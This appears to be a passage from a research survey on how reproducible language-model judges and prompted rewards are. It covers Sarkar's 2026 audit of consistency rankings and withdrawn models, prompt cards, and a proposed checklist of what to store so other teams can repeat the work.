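Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, audited his own study, in which language models listed the rules, conditions and other parts they found in prompts, rather than assigning credit or reward. He measured how much the lists from identical calls overlapped. The study is relevant because, like work on credit and reward, it used structured verdicts from language models and ranked the models by consistency.

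Sarkar ranked eight model variants on up to 22 prompts, with two to five runs per prompt. To test the ranking, he repeatedly drew a new sample from the same prompts, allowing duplicates, and ranked the models again. The last column shows which models the provider still offered when he checked on 17 August 2026.

| Model | Prompts | Average overlap | Kept its rank | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
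| minimax-m2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% | No |
| gemma3:12b | 22 | 0.94 | 68% | No |
| mistral-large-3:675b | 19 | 0.80 | 48% | Yes |
| ministral-3:8b | 19 | 0.77 | 27% | No |
| gpt-oss:20b | 20 | 0.76 | 47% | Yes |
| minimax-m2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% | Yes |
| qwen3-coder-next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% | No |
| gpt-oss:120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% | Yes |

Sarkar then examined seven claims and assumptions behind the study. Only the first one held.

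| Claim | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss:120b is the least reproducible | Held in 99% of the new samples |
| minimax-m2.1 is the most reproducible | Undecided between the top two models |
| The ranking does not depend on how he combined measurement sessions | Another reasonable rule changed four of the eight rows |
| Results settle after a certain number of runs | 50 or 80 of 98 cases settled early, depending on how he read an ambiguous tolerance |
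| DeepSeek and Zhipu models are inaccessible | Withdrawn; his own 60-second time limit is the likeliest cause |
| A stable answer is a correct one | Not supported |
| Others can rerun the study | No |

The rule for combining sessions also changed the main result. Every run found the same parts in 27.6 per cent of cases under one rule and 20.5 per cent under the other, though the models' outputs were identical.

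The larger Mistral model was slightly more consistent than the smaller one, with an overlap of 0.80 against 0.77, but it was less correct. It found 84 per cent of the parts marked in the prompts, while the smaller one found 94 per cent.

The claim about DeepSeek and Zhipu shows how software settings can be mistaken for a property of a model. Sarkar later tested 11 available models with two limits on reply length. Eight failed to return a readable answer within 1,500 tokens but succeeded with 8,000. A judge that reasons at length could fail in the same way, and a parser might then record "no reward" for steps the judge never finished assessing.

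### What happened after ten weeks

Sarkar took his measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When he checked the provider's service again about ten weeks later, it no longer offered ten of the 15 models named in the study, including four of the eight ranked models, so nobody can now run the original study through that service.

He could still use the 293 stored outputs to check the models' answers against the marked parts, classify their disagreements and find the error in his tolerance rule. But he only started saving raw outputs partway through, so none exist for gpt-oss:20b.

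All eight ranked models were open, so another team may be able to run a retired one on its own computers, though the numerical precision or software could differ from the provider's. Sarkar could not verify which weights the service had used under each name. If the provider had changed a model without changing its name, the change would have looked like random variation between calls.

Sarkar cites Johnson and Obradovich, who could no longer rerun the prompts from their own study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003. Kwon and colleagues used a related model, text-davinci-002, as their negotiation judge, whereas Motif used a Llama 2 model that other teams can download and keep.

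### From prompt cards to a record for rewards

*What You Prompt Is What You Get* (Caut, Zenebe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document called a prompt card, adapted from the model card, which summarizes a trained model's details, uses and limits. The prompt card adds sections on the data in the prompt, the context (such as role instructions and worked examples), how the parts of the prompt fit together, and data security. It also includes the exact version of the language model.

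Caut and colleagues illustrate the card with prompts that turn numbers into text, such as a football player's statistics into a scouting report. They leave out the model card's section on metrics because standard measures are hard to apply to such text. A card for a prompted reward needs more than this, because the reward's outputs are numbers or labels that directly affect training. A diagram of the prompt's parts is also not enough to repeat a call. In the MiniHack tests, removing the spaces between map cells sharply reduced the number of successes one judge found, and a diagram would probably not show those spaces.

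The following record combines the prompt card with what the two audits found missing or useful.

| Item | What to keep | What another team can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered prompts | The full text of every call, with the log filled in and all spaces and line breaks intact | Ask the same judge, or a new one, exactly the same question |
| Model version and precision | The exact weights if available, otherwise the provider's version name; the precision, software and dates of the calls | Rerun the test on the same backbone, or identify what changed |
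| Decoding settings | Temperature, sampling seed, reply limit, time limit and batch settings | Repeat the calls under the same conditions |
| Parser and reward formula | The code, including its rules for ties, refusals and unreadable replies | Recalculate every reward from the replies |
| Raw verdicts | Every complete reply, including failures, and any probabilities | Test another parser or tie rule without new calls |
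| Repeats | Labels that show which replies came from identical calls | Estimate call variation |
| Alternative wordings | The text of each wording and all its verdicts | Recalculate the wording effect, or add wordings while the judge is available |
| Training seeds | The seeds, starting weights, settings and results of all runs | Retrain the policy and compare the spread between runs |

The record should include all runs, not only the best one. The team should choose the number of wordings and repeats based on the size of the effect it wants to detect, as in Feng and colleagues' calculations.

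The dates can help reveal a change in a hosted model. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict in 97 per cent of identical calls on one day, but a month later only 85 per cent of its verdicts on the same prompts match the old ones. With enough prompts, this drop would suggest that the provider had changed the model or its settings. A team that made each call only once would have no same-day agreement rate to compare with the later one.

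### What stored verdicts can't replace

Once a hosted judge is no longer available, other teams can still use its stored verdicts to check the original calculations. They can also send the stored prompts to a replacement judge and measure how often it agrees with the old one. But they can't test the old judge with a new wording, temperature or episode. If the first team made only one call per prompt, nobody can later measure how much the judge's verdicts varied between identical calls.

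Whether another team can still retrain the policy depends on when the judge made its judgments. Motif's judge gave all its preferences before the agents began training. Anyone with those stored preferences could train a new message reward and new agents under different seeds without calling the judge again. Reward programs such as Eureka's also still work when the model that wrote them is no longer available.

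CAPO's judge, by contrast, reviews the solutions that the policy writes during training. A run with another seed would produce different solutions, which would have no stored verdicts. Without the original judge's weights, the team would have to use a different judge and would therefore be testing a different backbone.
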